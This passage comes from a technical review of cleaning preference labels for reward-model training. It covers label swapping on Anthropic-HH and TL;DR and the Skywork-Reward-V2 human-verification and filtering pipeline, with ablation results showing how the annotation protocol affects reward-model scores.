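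The gain from swapping on Anthropic-HH is too large to be due to chance in which prompts were tested, but the gain on TL;DR could be. Xu and colleagues conclude that the swaps corrected more labels than they spoiled. That is plausible for Anthropic-HH, where PrefCleanBench also found some benefit from swapping, but a training gain is only indirect evidence that more than half of the swapped pairs were mislabelled.

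### Skywork-Reward-V2: human checks for 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* applies human verification on a much larger scale by using a small number of checked labels to guide language models. People first verified labels under a protocol that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and run the code for programming questions. The system then tested a reward model on these labels. For each pair the model got wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs, and language models labelled them with the help of similar human-verified examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

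The rest of the 40 million pairs went through automatic filters. A pair kept its label if the best reward model from the first stage predicted the same label. Otherwise, language models chose the label. Another reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, also checked the pairs. About 26 million pairs remained. This filtering is efficient, but it accepts any wrong label that the reward models also predict.

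Ablations on the first round suggest that the human contribution was essential. Filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human curation. The language models were from 2025, so stronger ones might narrow the difference.

The way people checked the labels mattered too:

| What the annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
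|---|---|
| No curation | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different subset under each of the three conditions. Reward models trained on these subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain from plain re-reading could be chance. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is much more convincing. A developer with a fixed budget should probably review fewer pairs thoroughly rather than give more pairs a two-minute review without tools.

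Removing pairs from a dataset this large does little harm. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while using about 290,000 curated pairs produced a model that beat the previous best open reward model.

Swapping the labels on some of the 14 million discarded pairs and adding them to the training data raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The developers didn't verify the swapped labels, and they warn that some may be noisy and that not every discarded pair was wrong. Having people re-read a few hundred of the swapped pairs would give a direct estimate of how many swaps were right.
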